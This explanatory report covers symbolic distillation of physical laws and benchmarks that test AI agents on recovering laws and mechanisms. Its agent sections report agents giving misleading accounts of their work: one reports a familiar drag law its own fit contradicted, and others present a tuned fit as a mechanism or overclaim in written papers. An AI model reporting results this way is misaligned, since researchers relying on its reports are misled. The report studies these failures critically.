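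The probabilities in an ensemble depend on the prior, the permitted operators, the maximum length and the assumed noise, and any of these can make the formulas agree. The probabilities are most trustworthy within the range of the data. Ibata and colleagues therefore reported their five galaxy formulas as a family and separately estimated the slope of the curve on a logarithmic scale, only where they judged the data sufficient. Near the low end of the measured accelerations, the slope was 0.48 ± 0.04, consistent with the ½ that MOND requires, although they could not tell which formula was right.

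## What has distillation shown where no law was known?

Lemos and colleagues could check their result against Newton's published law. Most research has no known answer to compare with, so researchers have to judge a new formula by other evidence. It also matters where the formula came from. Two cosmology studies distilled a trained network into new formulas. A study of electrically charged dust trained networks on laboratory measurements, then fitted a known formula to the networks' output. Studies of turbulence and of materials fitted equations directly to data.

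### A new formula for dark matter

Dark matter makes up about 85 percent of the matter in the universe. It collects in clumps called halos, whose gravity pulls in the gas that forms stars. Cranmer and colleagues took 215,854 halos from a simulation and trained a graph network to predict each halo's overdensity, δ, from the properties of the halo and its neighbours. Overdensity is the fraction by which the density of matter around a halo exceeds the cosmic average, so a δ of 1 means twice the average.

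For comparison, the team wrote a formula by hand. It adds up the mass of all halos within about 60 million light years and multiplies the total by a term that depends on the halo's own mass. Distillation returned

δ = C₁ + e/(C₂ + C₃M)

e = sum over neighbours of (C₄ + m)/(C₅ + (C₆d)^C₇)

where M is the halo's own mass, m is a neighbour's mass, d is the distance between them, and the Cs are fitted constants. The average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for the hand-made formula and 0.421 for guessing the same value every time.

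The formula makes rough physical sense, because heavier and closer neighbours count for more. But overdensity is an average of the matter around a halo, so a formula that adds up nearby mass, with less weight for distant mass, is partly a way to estimate that average from the halos alone. Other features, such as the halo's own mass in the denominator, are harder to explain, and the team left their interpretation to a future study.

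The new formula also has seven adjustable constants, compared with three in the hand-made one. Seven constants are too few to fit 215,854 halos individually, so the improvement is not simple overfitting. But part of it may come from replacing the sharp cutoff at 60 million light years with a gradual decline, a change an astronomer could have made by hand.

A second formula used speeds instead of masses and did about as well as the hand-made one, with an error of 0.120. A heavy halo pulls its neighbours to higher speeds, so relative speed can stand in for mass. The team thought this version might be useful because astronomers can measure velocities more directly than masses.

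To test extrapolation, Cranmer and colleagues withheld the 20 percent of halos in the densest surroundings, those with δ above 1. They trained a new network on the rest, and distilling it produced a formula of the same form.

| | Error on training halos | Error on withheld halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Distilled formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network was more accurate on familiar halos, so it had learned something about them that the formula leaves out. On the withheld halos, the network's error more than doubled, while the formula's rose by a tenth. Finding the same form twice suggests the formula was not a chance result of one search. However, the withheld halos came from the same simulated universe at the same moment. The comparison also omits the hand-made formula, which might have extrapolated well too.

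Cranmer and colleagues called their result a new law, but no later study seems to have tested, used or explained it. Jespersen (2026) reviews the field in *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* and cites their work for recovering force laws, but does not mention the dark matter formula when surveying cosmology. Testing the formula would take little effort because the simulation came from a public collection. Someone could apply the formula to other simulations in that collection without refitting the constants.

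### One formula for many simulated universes

A later formula for the density of matter went through many more tests. In *A universal equation to predict Ωₘ from halo and galaxy catalogues*, Shao, de Santi and colleagues (2023) trained a graph network to infer Ωₘ, the share of the universe's energy that consists of matter. They trained and tested it on 1,000 simulated universes with Ωₘ from 0.1 to 0.5. The network received the position and speed of each halo and passed messages between halos less than about 6.5 million light years apart.

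The team first shrank the network to make distillation practical. An earlier, larger network had a typical error of 5.6 percent. The small one had a single round of messages, with two numbers per message, and an error of about 6.4 percent. PySR found five formulas to replace its parts, and together they had an error of 6.7 percent after some editing, so little accuracy was lost at either step. One of the five assigns a number to each halo:

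1.21^v × 0.77^(3.29E₁ + E₂) + 0.12

Here v is the halo's speed on a standardised scale, and E₁ and E₂ are the sums of its incoming messages. A reader can calculate with this formula but would struggle to see why it should hold.

Shao and colleagues tried to interpret only the two message formulas, which depend mainly on the difference in speed between neighbouring halos. Large differences may indicate strong gravity, and therefore more matter, but the team calls this speculative. The search had originally returned arbitrary mixtures of the two speeds in these formulas, and the researchers replaced them with the difference. This made the formulas simpler and, according to the team, more accurate, but it means the published equations are partly the researchers' own work.

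The equations did well on halos from five other programs that simulate gravity and from four that also simulate gas and stars. These programs use different numerical methods, so the equations can't depend on a quirk of the program that produced the training data. But the programs share the same theory of gravity and the same general model of the universe, so agreement among them doesn't show that the equations describe the real universe.

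Telescopes see galaxies, not halos, but both the network and the equations gave poor results on simulated galaxies. The team then tuned one constant in the equations separately for each suite of simulations. This constant sets the scale for speeds and was originally 129 kilometres per second. The table shows the tuned values and the resulting errors, first for all catalogues and then only for those with 1,000 to 6,000 galaxies, the range of halo counts used in training.

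| Simulation suite | Tuned constant (km/s) | Error, all catalogues (%) | Error, 1,000 to 6,000 galaxies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 126.5 | 15.4 | 9.8 |
| IllustrisTNG | 99.6 | 12.9 | 10.3 |
| Magneticum | 147.2 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| SB28 | 100.0 | 16.2 | 12.2 |
| SIMBA | 122.5 | 8.5 | 8.3 |
| SWIFT-EAGLE | 114.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

These errors are small considering that the equations came from simulations without any gas or stars. However, the team tuned the constant by comparing predictions with the true Ωₘ of each simulated universe. In the real universe, Ωₘ is the quantity to be estimated, and the team left open how to set the constant without knowing it. The SWIFT-EAGLE result is the best in the table but the least informative, because every universe in that set has an Ωₘ of 0.3, so tuning a single constant could bring all the predictions close to the right answer.

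Shao and colleagues conclude that the equations extrapolate to galaxies better than the network does. The comparison is uneven because the same constant scales the network's input speeds, and tuning it might have helped the network too.

The word "universal" in the title is also too strong, because a law of nature should not depend on how many faint galaxies an astronomer includes. The last of the five formulas adds up contributions from every object in the simulated box, so its result depends on how many objects the catalogue lists. Catalogues with unusually few galaxies tended to give values of Ωₘ that were too low.

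Two later papers used networks instead of the equations. *Field-level simulation-based inference with galaxy catalogs* (2023) inferred Ωₘ from each galaxy's position on the sky and its speed along the line of sight. These quantities are closer to what telescopes measure than the three-dimensional positions and speeds that the equations require. *Inductive Biases in Field-Level Cosmological Inference from Galaxy Catalogs* (2026) found that networks predicted better on both familiar and unfamiliar simulations when they could relate nearby galaxies to one another.

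### Dust that breaks a textbook rule

The dusty plasma experiments, in which grains departed from the standard rule for their charge, used real measurements. In *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023) floated 9 to 18 plastic grains above an electrode in argon gas and recorded their paths in three dimensions. A magnet under the grains kept them circulating, so they passed each other at many distances.

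The team assumed that a grain's horizontal acceleration depends only on forces from other grains, forces from the surroundings, and drag from the gas. It trained three networks together, one for each. Their combined prediction had an R² above 0.99 on measurements left out of training in all five experiments.

The team points out that errors in two parts can cancel and still leave a good total, so it estimated each grain's mass in two ways. The first estimate used drag, which depends on the grain's diameter and so gives its mass if the density is known. The second used the forces between grains, because a heavier grain accelerates less under the same force. The two estimates agreed closely, although they came from different networks.

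The networks also learned forces that were not equal and opposite. For two nearly identical grains at different heights, the upper one was pushed about twice as hard as the lower one when they were close together. Theory had predicted this kind of imbalance, because ions streaming past a grain collect beneath it and attract the grain below. A network like that of Lemos and colleagues, which makes forces equal and opposite by design, could not have represented this imbalance.

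There was no search for a formula. For grains at the same height, Yu and colleagues fitted a standard expression to the output of the interaction network:

force = (A/ρ)(1/ρ + 1/λ)e^(−ρ/λ)

Here ρ is the horizontal distance, A is proportional to the product of the two charges, and λ is the screening length, the distance over which the plasma weakens the repulsion. This resembles the last step of symbolic distillation, but physicists chose the form of the equation and fitted only the constants to the network.

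The constants contradicted two common assumptions. The screening length varied by almost a factor of three between pairs of grains and was longer for larger grains, whereas in simple theory it depends only on the plasma. Charge grew as mass to a power between 0.30 and 0.80, rather than as the cube root of mass. The largest grains, 12.8 micrometres in diameter, were about four times as heavy as the smallest, which were 8.0 micrometres. The cube-root rule would give the largest grains 1.6 times the charge of the smallest, but a power of 0.80 gives them about 3.1 times.

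The team checked whether the method itself had produced these departures by applying it to simulated grains that obeyed the standard rules. The method recovered the charges and masses well, which supports the finding about charge. But the inferred screening length was 35 percent too short when the simulation included the ions beneath each grain, so the fitted λ describes the combined effect of the grains and their ions. The fits to the real data also differed systematically from the network's output, so the standard expression is only an approximation.

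The evidence for a new rule is weaker than the evidence against the old one. *Infer force laws in many-body dusty plasma systems*, a conference abstract by Yu, Burton and colleagues, reported a scaling law in which charge grows as mass to the power 0.74. The fuller analysis replaced that single power with a range of powers that rise with gas pressure, but the five experiments covered only three pressures. The team has no explanation for the trend. Collisions between ions and gas atoms become more frequent at higher pressure, but they should push the power below one third.

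Emory University's *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma* (2025) presents the work as a rare case of AI discovering new physical laws. Emory University's *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026) reports that the paper on this work later won a prize from the journal PNAS. "New physics" is a fair description if it means that careful measurements contradict a standard rule, but the team has not yet found a law to replace that rule.

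### The formula that fitted well and failed

Climate models divide the atmosphere and ocean into grid cells and can't simulate eddies smaller than a cell. These eddies still affect the larger flow, so a model needs a formula, called a closure, that estimates their effect from the flow it can simulate.

In *Learning Closed-form Equations for Subgrid-scale Closures from High-fidelity Data*, Jakhar, Guan and colleagues (2023) looked for closures in two-dimensional simulations detailed enough to include the small eddies. They blurred the flow to the resolution of a coarse grid and calculated the stress, the force per unit area that the lost eddies exert on the remaining flow. They then used sparse regression similar to SINDy to search these data directly for an equation for the stress.

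The search kept returning the same form of equation for different flows and for most ways of blurring them. If A is the 2×2 table of rates at which the two velocity components change in the two directions, and Aᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, the equation is

stress = (Δ²/12)·AAᵀ

where Δ is the width of the blur. Its correlation with the true stress was above 0.95. It was also already known. Researchers had derived it in the 1970s as the leading term of a Taylor series, which approximates a smooth function by adding up successively finer corrections.

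Coarse simulations that used the equation became unstable, even though it was an excellent result by the usual standards: it was short, fit the data accurately, came out the same from many datasets and could be derived from theory. Laure Zanna and Thomas Bolton had run into the same problem in 2020 with a similar equation learned from ocean simulations.

Jakhar and colleagues traced the failure in two-dimensional turbulence to the fact that this equation transfers no energy between the large flow and the eddies. Real eddies drain energy from the large flow in some places and return it in others. The equation's rate of transfer is proportional to the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of A²Aᵀ. In a fluid that can't be compressed, the trace of A is zero. Squaring any 2×2 table with zero trace gives a multiple of the identity table, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The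 trace of A²Aᵀ is therefore that multiple times the trace of Aᵀ, which is zero.

An equation can thus match the overall pattern of the stress almost perfectly but miss the small part that transfers energy. Ranking closures by fit alone would have selected the equation that failed over older closures that treat small eddies as extra friction. The older closures' correlation with the true stress is below 0.5, but they keep simulations stable because they always remove energy.

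In a sequel, *An Analytical and AI-discovered Stable, Accurate, and Generalizable Subgrid-scale Closure*, Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh (2025) changed how they chose from the list of equations. As in other searches, they had stopped adding terms when accuracy levelled off. When they measured accuracy by stress alone, it levelled off at the known equation. When they also scored the energy transfer in both directions, it levelled off one term later. The search had picked that term, the next in the same Taylor series, from 930 candidates.

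The longer equation had a correlation of about 0.99 with the true stress and produced about 62 percent of the true energy transfer. Coarse simulations that used it stayed stable over long runs and reproduced the frequency of extreme swirls, which stand in for extreme weather. This required a grid fine enough to capture at least 80 percent of the flow's enstrophy, a measure of the strength of its swirling. A third term raised the energy transfer to 78 percent but made little difference to the simulations.

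Jakhar and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have derived the longer equation decades ago. Researchers had little reason to try, because the shorter one was unstable and nobody knew why. Jakhar and colleagues learned from the search which extra term was worth adding, and recognised the Taylor series only afterwards. The tests cover four kinds of simulated two-dimensional flow, which is far from a working climate model.

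### Equations for materials

Materials scientists often have small, noisy datasets with many variables. For example, the hardness of a thin metal film depends on the size of its crystal grains, leftover stress and dissolved atoms. All of these affect the film's X-ray scattering pattern, which can contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. *Interpretable neural equation learning for high-dimensional materials data* applies an equation-learner to simulations of mixed materials and measurements of deposited films. For complex data such as images, another network first compresses the input into fewer variables.

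The method turns a network into an equation by repeatedly cutting connections and retraining what remains, so the equation is fitted directly to the data rather than distilled from a separate network. Yao and colleagues did distil a network for molecules binding to metals, but their readable formula lost most of its accuracy.

Each round of cutting removes the connections with the lowest contribution:

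contribution = |weight × average signal through the connection|

This formula takes the average before the absolute value, so a signal that swings evenly between positive and negative, such as a sine wave, averages to about zero. The method could cut the connection carrying that signal early, even if it matters a great deal.

The team then ranks the resulting equations by

score = (N/2)·log(mean squared error) + λ × number of connections

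where N is the number of data points, λ is typically between 0.25 and 1, and lower scores are better. With 100 data points and λ = 1, an extra connection improves the score if it reduces the mean squared error by more than about 2 percent. The Bayesian information criterion would demand about 4.5 percent for an extra constant. The ranking is therefore fairly lenient towards long equations, which is risky with small, noisy datasets.

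The team reports the whole family of equations, not just the top-ranked one, along with measures of how much each term contributes and how uncertain the predictions are. It treats these new materials equations as hypotheses for experiments to test. That caution is sensible because, when tested on known laws, the method often made almost perfect predictions using equations with the wrong structure.

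### Derivation, new data or use?

The cosmology, plasma and turbulence formulas have different kinds of support.

| Formula | Fitted to | Explanation from theory | Tests beyond the original fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark matter overdensity | Network trained on one simulation | Partial | Densest halos in the same simulation |
| Ωₘ from halos and galaxies | Network trained on many simulations | Speculative | Other simulation programs, and galaxies after tuning |
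| Force between dust grains | Networks trained on measurements | Known approximate form, unexplained constants | Second estimate of mass, simulated control |
| Turbulence, one term | Simulation data | Taylor series | Unstable in use |
| Turbulence, two terms | Simulation data | Taylor series | Stable in use on fine enough grids |

The one-term turbulence equation shows that a derivation is not enough. The Taylor series shows that the equation approximates the stress, but it does not guarantee anything about energy. A derivation is still valuable once a formula works, because it fixes the constants. The constants in the two-term equation depend only on the width of the blur, so a user can move to a different flow without retuning. Shao and colleagues had no theory for predicting how their speed constant should change from one suite of simulations to the next, so they had to fit it each time.

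Success on new data is stronger evidence when the data could have exposed a likely mistake. Halos simulated by other programs could have revealed a dependence on numerical quirks, but not an error in the cosmological model that all the programs share. The second mass estimate in the dust experiments was a stronger test because the two masses would probably have disagreed if the networks had failed to separate drag from the forces between grains.

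Using a closure in a simulation is a severe test because the formula's errors at each step alter the flow it receives at the next. Stability alone is weak evidence, however, because the older friction-like closures are also stable but misrepresent the stress and the extremes. The two-term equation is the most trustworthy of these results because it met all three requirements, and each requirement makes up for a weakness in the others.

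Neither of the two best-supported results came from symbolic distillation in the strict sense, because the turbulence study had no network and the dust study did not search for a formula. The two cosmological formulas did come from distilled networks, but neither has been fully explained or tested on telescope observations. This is partly because few astrophysics articles that use graph networks apply them to real data. Jespersen found that only one in six does, excluding articles on instrumentation. The dust study suggests a more modest role for distillation that researchers could test in the laboratory now. Its networks separated forces that nobody could measure separately, and a symbolic search on the interaction network's output might find a better expression than the standard one, whose errors are already visible.

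## Does an AI agent that finds the law also find the mechanism?

In the studies of dark matter, dust and turbulence, people designed the analysis and interpreted the formulas. Much of this work can now be done by AI agents, which are language models that run code, fit equations and sometimes choose their own experiments. Researchers who test agents on problems with hidden answers have begun to score law recovery and mechanism recovery separately. Law recovery means finding the correct formula relating the observed quantities, and mechanism recovery means finding the hidden cause that makes the formula hold.

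Planetary motion shows the difference. Kepler found from observations that the square of a planet's period T is proportional to the cube of its distance r from the Sun. For a circular orbit,

T² = kr³

Newton explained why. A planet moving in a circle accelerates towards the centre at 4π²r/T², and the Sun's gravity supplies an acceleration of GM/r², where M is the Sun's mass and G is the gravitational constant. Setting the two equal gives

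T² = (4π²/GM)r³

Both formulas fit the planets equally well, but only Newton's shows that k depends on the Sun's mass. From that we can work out that planets at the same distances from a star twice as heavy would have periods shorter by a factor of √2.

Philosophers have no agreed definition of a mechanism. Stuart Glennan proposed in 1996 that a mechanism is a system whose parts produce a behaviour by interacting under causal laws, and many rival definitions followed within a decade, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*. Agent benchmarks also use the word in different ways, so readers can't compare their scores directly.

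### Why benchmarks disguise the laws

A language model's training data includes most famous equations. If a table's columns are labeled "orbital period" and "distance", the model can write down Kepler's law without using the numbers, and the answer looks the same as one discovered from the data.

*LLM-SRBench*, a benchmark of 239 problems, is designed to prevent this. In 111 of them, a known equation appears in an unfamiliar form. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, could become a formula for distance, r = √(Gm₁m₂/F). The other 128 problems use synthetic equations from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science. When the benchmark came out in 2025, the best system recovered 31.5 percent of the equations.

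Scores have risen a great deal since then. 机器之心's *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026), a Chinese news report on Tsinghua University's research, gives results for SRHarness, a set of tools that a team at the university built for agents that search for equations. SRHarness gives a language model ready-made tools for analysing data, fitting constants and searching for formulas. It also stores every candidate formula with its error and complexity, so the agent doesn't have to rely on its conversation history, and controls when the agent continues a line of search or starts again.

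The team tested SRHarness on the 111 rearranged equations, first with the scientific background and the meanings of the variables, and then without them. The table shows the share of equations recovered by SRHarness, by an earlier agent called *SR-Scientist* (2025) and by Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent.

| Agent | With names (%) | Names hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SRHarness with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 93.69 | 72.97 |
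| SR-Scientist | 62.16 | 39.64 |
| Codex with DeepSeek V4 Flash | – | 20.72 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | – | 68.47 |

SRHarness and SR-Scientist each scored more than 20 percentage points lower when the names were hidden. Names carry legitimate information, such as which quantities have the same units, so the drop doesn't prove that the agents had recited a fifth of the formulas. But a score on named problems clearly overstates what an agent can find from numbers alone.

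The tools matter too, since the same language model recovered more than three times as many equations with SRHarness as with Codex. In a separate test, recovery fell from 74.47 to 66.67 percent when the agent could see only its best formula so far instead of the stored candidates.

Another way to keep an agent from relying on a memorized law is to change the law. *NewtonBench* (2025) has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, and in one of them gravity might fall off as 1/r^1.5 instead of 1/r². The agent chooses experiments on a simulated system, which may contain other equations as well as the altered law. GPT-5, the best of the 11 models in the original tests, recovered 75.9 percent of the laws overall but only 40.3 percent in the most complex systems, according to a summary in Paper Notes' *NewtonBench*. Access to a code interpreter made the stronger models worse. *Explore, Then Commit* (2026)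 links some failures of this kind to agents settling on a hypothesis too soon.

### How the answers are scored

Most of these benchmarks score the formula and its predictions separately. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) describes the procedure for NewtonBench. A language model judges whether the agent's formula is mathematically equivalent to the hidden law, ignoring the values of physical constants. A program then compares predictions on 5,000 inputs, using the typical size of

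log(predicted value + 1) − log(true value + 1)

Adding 1 makes this measure insensitive to errors in small quantities. If the agent predicts 2,000 when the true value is 1,000, the difference is about 0.69. If it predicts 0.002 when the true value is 0.001, the difference is only about 0.001, although the prediction is also double the true value. A wrong law could therefore get an excellent predictive score wherever the outputs are small.

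Predictions can also look perfect because they are tested only within the range of the original data. *Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (2026) reports DeepSeek-V4's results on LLM-SRBench's synthetic problems, where a formula passes if its predictions stay within 10 percent of the true values. In chemistry, the formulas passed on all 36 problems within the range of the data but on only 25 outside it. In physics, they passed on 41 of 43 within the range and 30 outside it.

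*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* directly tests whether models remember published formulas, using 118 problems from current research. Fourteen models received only a description of the variables and had five attempts to write the best published formula for each problem. All 14 reproduced the formula in at least three of the five attempts for 11 problems, and none met that threshold for 46. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest recall, at 44.1 percent.

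The benchmark also scores whether a formula respects known science. One model's best-fitting formula for a problem in nuclear physics contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in how well they fitted new data, the better-fitting one was also more scientifically valid only 53.6 percent of the time, counting ties in validity as half, compared with 50 percent by chance. Weaker models often came up with formulas as good as those of the leading models but then submitted worse ones, so part of their difficulty was choosing which formula to submit.

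An agent can even choose a familiar law over its own evidence. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, Chauhan (2026) gave a Claude agent observations from simulated worlds with altered laws and neutral variable names. In one world, drag grew as speed to the power 1.6. The agent's fit gave a power of about 1.54, but it reported ordinary linear drag because that was simpler. All five drag equations passed the prediction tests, but only one had the right power.

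The opposite happened when gravity weakened with distance as 1/r^2.3. The agent found the exponent in four of five runs, but only one of the five equations predicted long orbits well enough to pass, perhaps because small errors in the constants built up. Chauhan had graded results for only 22 of 60 planned runs, so the rates are rough. Chauhan also calls finding the right exponent "mechanism recovery", but by this report's definitions it is law recovery.

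### Laws without mechanisms

The Tsinghua team built a second benchmark, MechBench, to test whether an agent finds the hidden cause. It starts with 16 families of real mechanisms from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. The team changed each one in scientifically sensible ways, up to five changes at a time, so that a textbook answer would be wrong. This produced 512 problems, with a core set of 80 for closer study. The agent receives observations and some scientific background, and must submit both the law and the mechanism.

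The team scores a mechanism by using it to calculate an internal quantity that the law alone doesn't determine. 机器之心 gives the example of a planet's acceleration towards its star. This example is slightly weak, because anyone can derive the acceleration, 4π²/(kr²), from Kepler's law and the geometry of a circle without knowing what causes it. A stricter test would be to ask what happens when the star's mass doubles.

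The team also removed problems for which it found another reasonable mechanism that would produce the same observations. Otherwise, agents would lose marks for failing to distinguish between mechanisms that fit the data equally well. Real research includes such ambiguous problems, so the scores may overstate how well the agents would do there.

The table gives the results on the core set. The counts follow from the published percentages.

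| Model | Laws recovered | Mechanisms recovered | Mechanism also right when the law was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex | 28 of 80 (35.00%) | 11 of 80 (13.75%) | 10 of 28 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58 of 80 (72.50%) | 38 of 80 (47.50%) | 33 of 58 |

For both models, a correct law was poor evidence that the model had found the correct mechanism. GPT-6 Astra, the newer model, had the right mechanism for 57 percent of the laws it recovered, compared with 36 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the hardest problems, which had five changes to the mechanism, GPT-6 Astra recovered half the laws but only 12.5 percent of the mechanisms.

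The team then gave the agent the correct law at the start. Mechanism recovery on the core set rose to 45 percent, from 13.75 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol working alone. Finding the law was therefore a large part of the difficulty, but the agent still got more than half the mechanisms wrong when it was given the law.

### Testing an explanation in words

Many scientific explanations aren't equations. A chemist might propose that a reaction slows down because molecules gradually block the surface of the catalyst. In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called MechHypoBench for explanations of this kind. They turned mechanisms from published papers into simulations, then ran the simulations using conditions recorded in unrelated real datasets. The resulting data are as irregular as real measurements, but their cause is known.

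The team tests an explanation by the predictions it supports, because people can describe the same mechanism in quite different words. A separate language model reads only the agent's explanation and estimates the probability that an outcome will rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changes and the others don't. The score is the share of hidden comparisons in which the most probable answer is correct. The agent doesn't make these predictions itself because it might use patterns it had noticed in the data but left out of its explanation.

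| Explanation given to the reader | Easy tasks (%) | Hard tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism, with equations | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| True mechanism, in words | 87.6 | 82.9 |
| From Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6 | 49.3 |
| From AI-Scientist-v2 | 59.2 | 43.8 |
| From Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.7 | 28.8 |
| Mismatched explanation | 38.1 | 39.9 |
| No explanation | 16.7 | 16.8 |

AI-Scientist-v2 is designed for research, but it did slightly worse than Codex, a general coding agent using the same GPT-5.6 Sol model.

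On hard tasks, the mismatched explanations, which serve as a baseline, scored higher than Claude Sonnet 5's. One reason is that the team scored missing or invalid answers as if the agent had given no explanation. Another is probably that any definite explanation leads the reader to predict a rise or a fall, which is often right by chance. On a second score, which penalises confident mistakes, the mismatched explanations were well behind. The percentages are therefore most informative near the top of the table, where even the best agent's explanations scored more than 30 points below a written description of the true mechanism on hard tasks.

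Agents also overlooked evidence they already had. When Xie and colleagues summarized for them how the outcome varied with each condition, without adding new data, scores rose by 10 points. Telling agents to keep structured notes of their findings raised scores by only about 2 points.

### Equal predictions, unequal insight

Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026) went further in *EurekaBench* and asked what a scientist could learn from the mechanism an agent proposes. Their 26 problems come from current research in six fields, including Antarctic ice flow and plasma behaviour in fusion reactors. Each agent had four hours to experiment on a simulator, then submitted an explanation and a program that makes predictions.

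Experts wrote 306 yes-or-no questions about what a good mechanism should reveal, such as why ice deforms differently when squeezed than when stretched. Two language models acted as judges and could run further experiments to test whether an insight followed from the agent's mechanism. The judges also checked whether the mechanism respected basic assumptions of the field.

| | Predictive accuracy (%) | Insights (%) | Problems with a failed basic check |
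|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4 | 42.4 | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4 | 29.4 | 10 of 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9 | 25.9 | 17 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 48.8 | 69.7 | 0 of 26 |

The comparison with people is uneven because the human entries are the published state of research on each problem, which took far longer than four hours, and some of the questions came from that research. But this can't explain the 13-point gap in insight between Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which predicted equally well.

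The insight scores may be too high. When the judges had no simulator and could credit only what the agent had worked out, Claude Fable 5.1's score fell from 42.4 to 22.7 percent, so almost half of its credit had depended on work by the judges.

Experts who read the agents' records found that the agents often treated a good fit as an explanation. In a problem about how worms search for food, an agent adjusted the strength of connections between nerve cells until the model gave the target response, then presented the adjusted model as the mechanism. In a fusion problem, Claude Fable 5.1 recognised that a result might be an artefact of a numerical setting but didn't change the setting to find out. A fusion expert rated Claude Fable 5.1's work above the other submissions and compared it to a master's student's.

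### When the write-up claims too much

Agents also write the reports that people read, and a complete paper isn't proof of a real result. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a test by Kirgis and colleagues in which agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues list the agents' poor judgement of what is good enough to publish as one cause.

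That test concerned research on AI, but agents also make unsound claims in physics. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* reports 28 attempts by coding agents to rediscover a known quantity that physicists use to tell particles apart in a detector. In eight attempts, the agent's result looked right, but the reasoning behind it failed when conditions changed. In another part of the study, five agents received a partly misleading hint. All five rejected the false part, but one defended its choice with physics that its own data contradicted, which shows that an agent can report its evidence honestly and still explain it wrongly.

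The newest AI models are better at detecting when a model of the world is wrong. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test in which an agent measures how heat moves through an unknown material and must report how uncertain its results are. In some cases, the agent's simulator leaves out real physics, such as heat escaping through the sides. Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 handled these cases reliably at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models recovered only at their highest reasoning settings.

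### Is a formula already understanding?

Even when an agent returns the correct law, people disagree about whether anyone has understood anything.

Many physicists would say that understanding a phenomenon means having a concise law for it. In a classic version of this view, the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim held that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and starting conditions. Later philosophers added that the best explanations cover many phenomena with few principles, which is close to the argument in *The Transmitter* that Newton's advance lay in compression. People who work on symbolic regression often assume that a concise formula provides understanding. *SR-Scientist*, for example, describes PySR as a tool for finding simple, interpretable expressions, as if people could interpret any simple formula.

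A well-known objection uses a flagpole. If the sun is at an angle α above the horizon,

length of shadow = height of pole ÷ tan α

An equation that gives the length of a pole's shadow from the pole's height also gives the height from the shadow, even though the height explains the shadow and not the reverse. A distilled equation has the same limitation, because an equals sign doesn't show which side is the cause.

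In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) therefore argue that discovery requires mechanisms scientists can reuse in new situations. They doubt that anyone can reliably extract such mechanisms from a network after ordinary training, and cite the transformer that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law. In their view, training has to encourage the network to learn them from the start. The graph networks that yielded Newton's law fit this argument, because their designers had built much of Newtonian mechanics into them.

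*Unsatz* (2026) provides some direct evidence that mechanisms are reusable. Agents investigated an artificial world, submitted a program for how it worked, and then moved to a related world. Agents that started with a correct program for the first world solved the related one in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. In a control world, a correct program made no clear difference, so the advantage probably came from the mechanism rather than from a longer head start.

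The line between laws and mechanisms is less sharp than the benchmarks suggest. Newton's law of gravitation can count as a mechanism because it explains Kepler's laws, but it can also count as a bare law because Newton offered no mechanism for gravity itself. Posner and colleagues accept this and treat a law as a mechanism with very broad scope. Siegel and Craver, in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, defend mechanistic explanation but also argue that some laws called "phenomenological", meaning that they describe what happens, do explain.

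A third group worries that a readable result makes people think they understand when they don't. *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* argues that in complex data, many incompatible mechanisms usually fit the observations equally well, so neither good predictions nor a coherent story is strong evidence for any of them. Language models make this worse because they tend to narrow a large set of possible explanations, leaving the reader with one fluent account and none of its rivals. The worry applies to mechanisms as much as to formulas, and an agent that offers a cause as well as an equation may be more persuasive without being better supported.

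The particle theorist Admir Greljo is less worried, and suggested in an interview with Malone that people could verify a fully automated scientist's answers by repeating its calculations and testing its predictions. That would expose many errors, but only if the tests can distinguish between the rival explanations. Chauhan's linear drag law passed both of its prediction tests, and repeating them would only have made the law look more secure.

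## What would a sound audit with a distilled equation include?

A sound audit consists of tests that a wrong equation would probably fail. A search found no agreed standard for such an audit, so the procedure in the table combines checks that different groups have used separately.

| Check | What the reviewer does | Error it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Writes down the claim, its range and the pass mark before seeing results | A claim that shifts to suit the results |
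| Seeds | Repeats training and search from several random starting points | A formula that came from one lucky run |
| Oracle control | Runs the same search on a model that has the true state variables | A search that could not have found the law |
| Shuffled data | Mixes up which outcome belongs to which input and repeats everything | A method that finds laws in noise |
| Rivals | Reports every formula that does nearly as well | A choice that rests on the scoring rule |
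| Uniqueness | Looks for hidden relations among the measured quantities | Equations that more of the same data could never separate |
| Worst case | Searches for the inputs where equation and network differ most | A good average that hides rare failures |
| New conditions | Measures outside the original range, or changes something in the system | A formula that fits only the original data |
| Units and limits | Checks that units balance and that extreme values make sense | A physically impossible formula |
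| Derivation | Tries to derive the formula from accepted theory | An accidental fit that conflicts with known laws |

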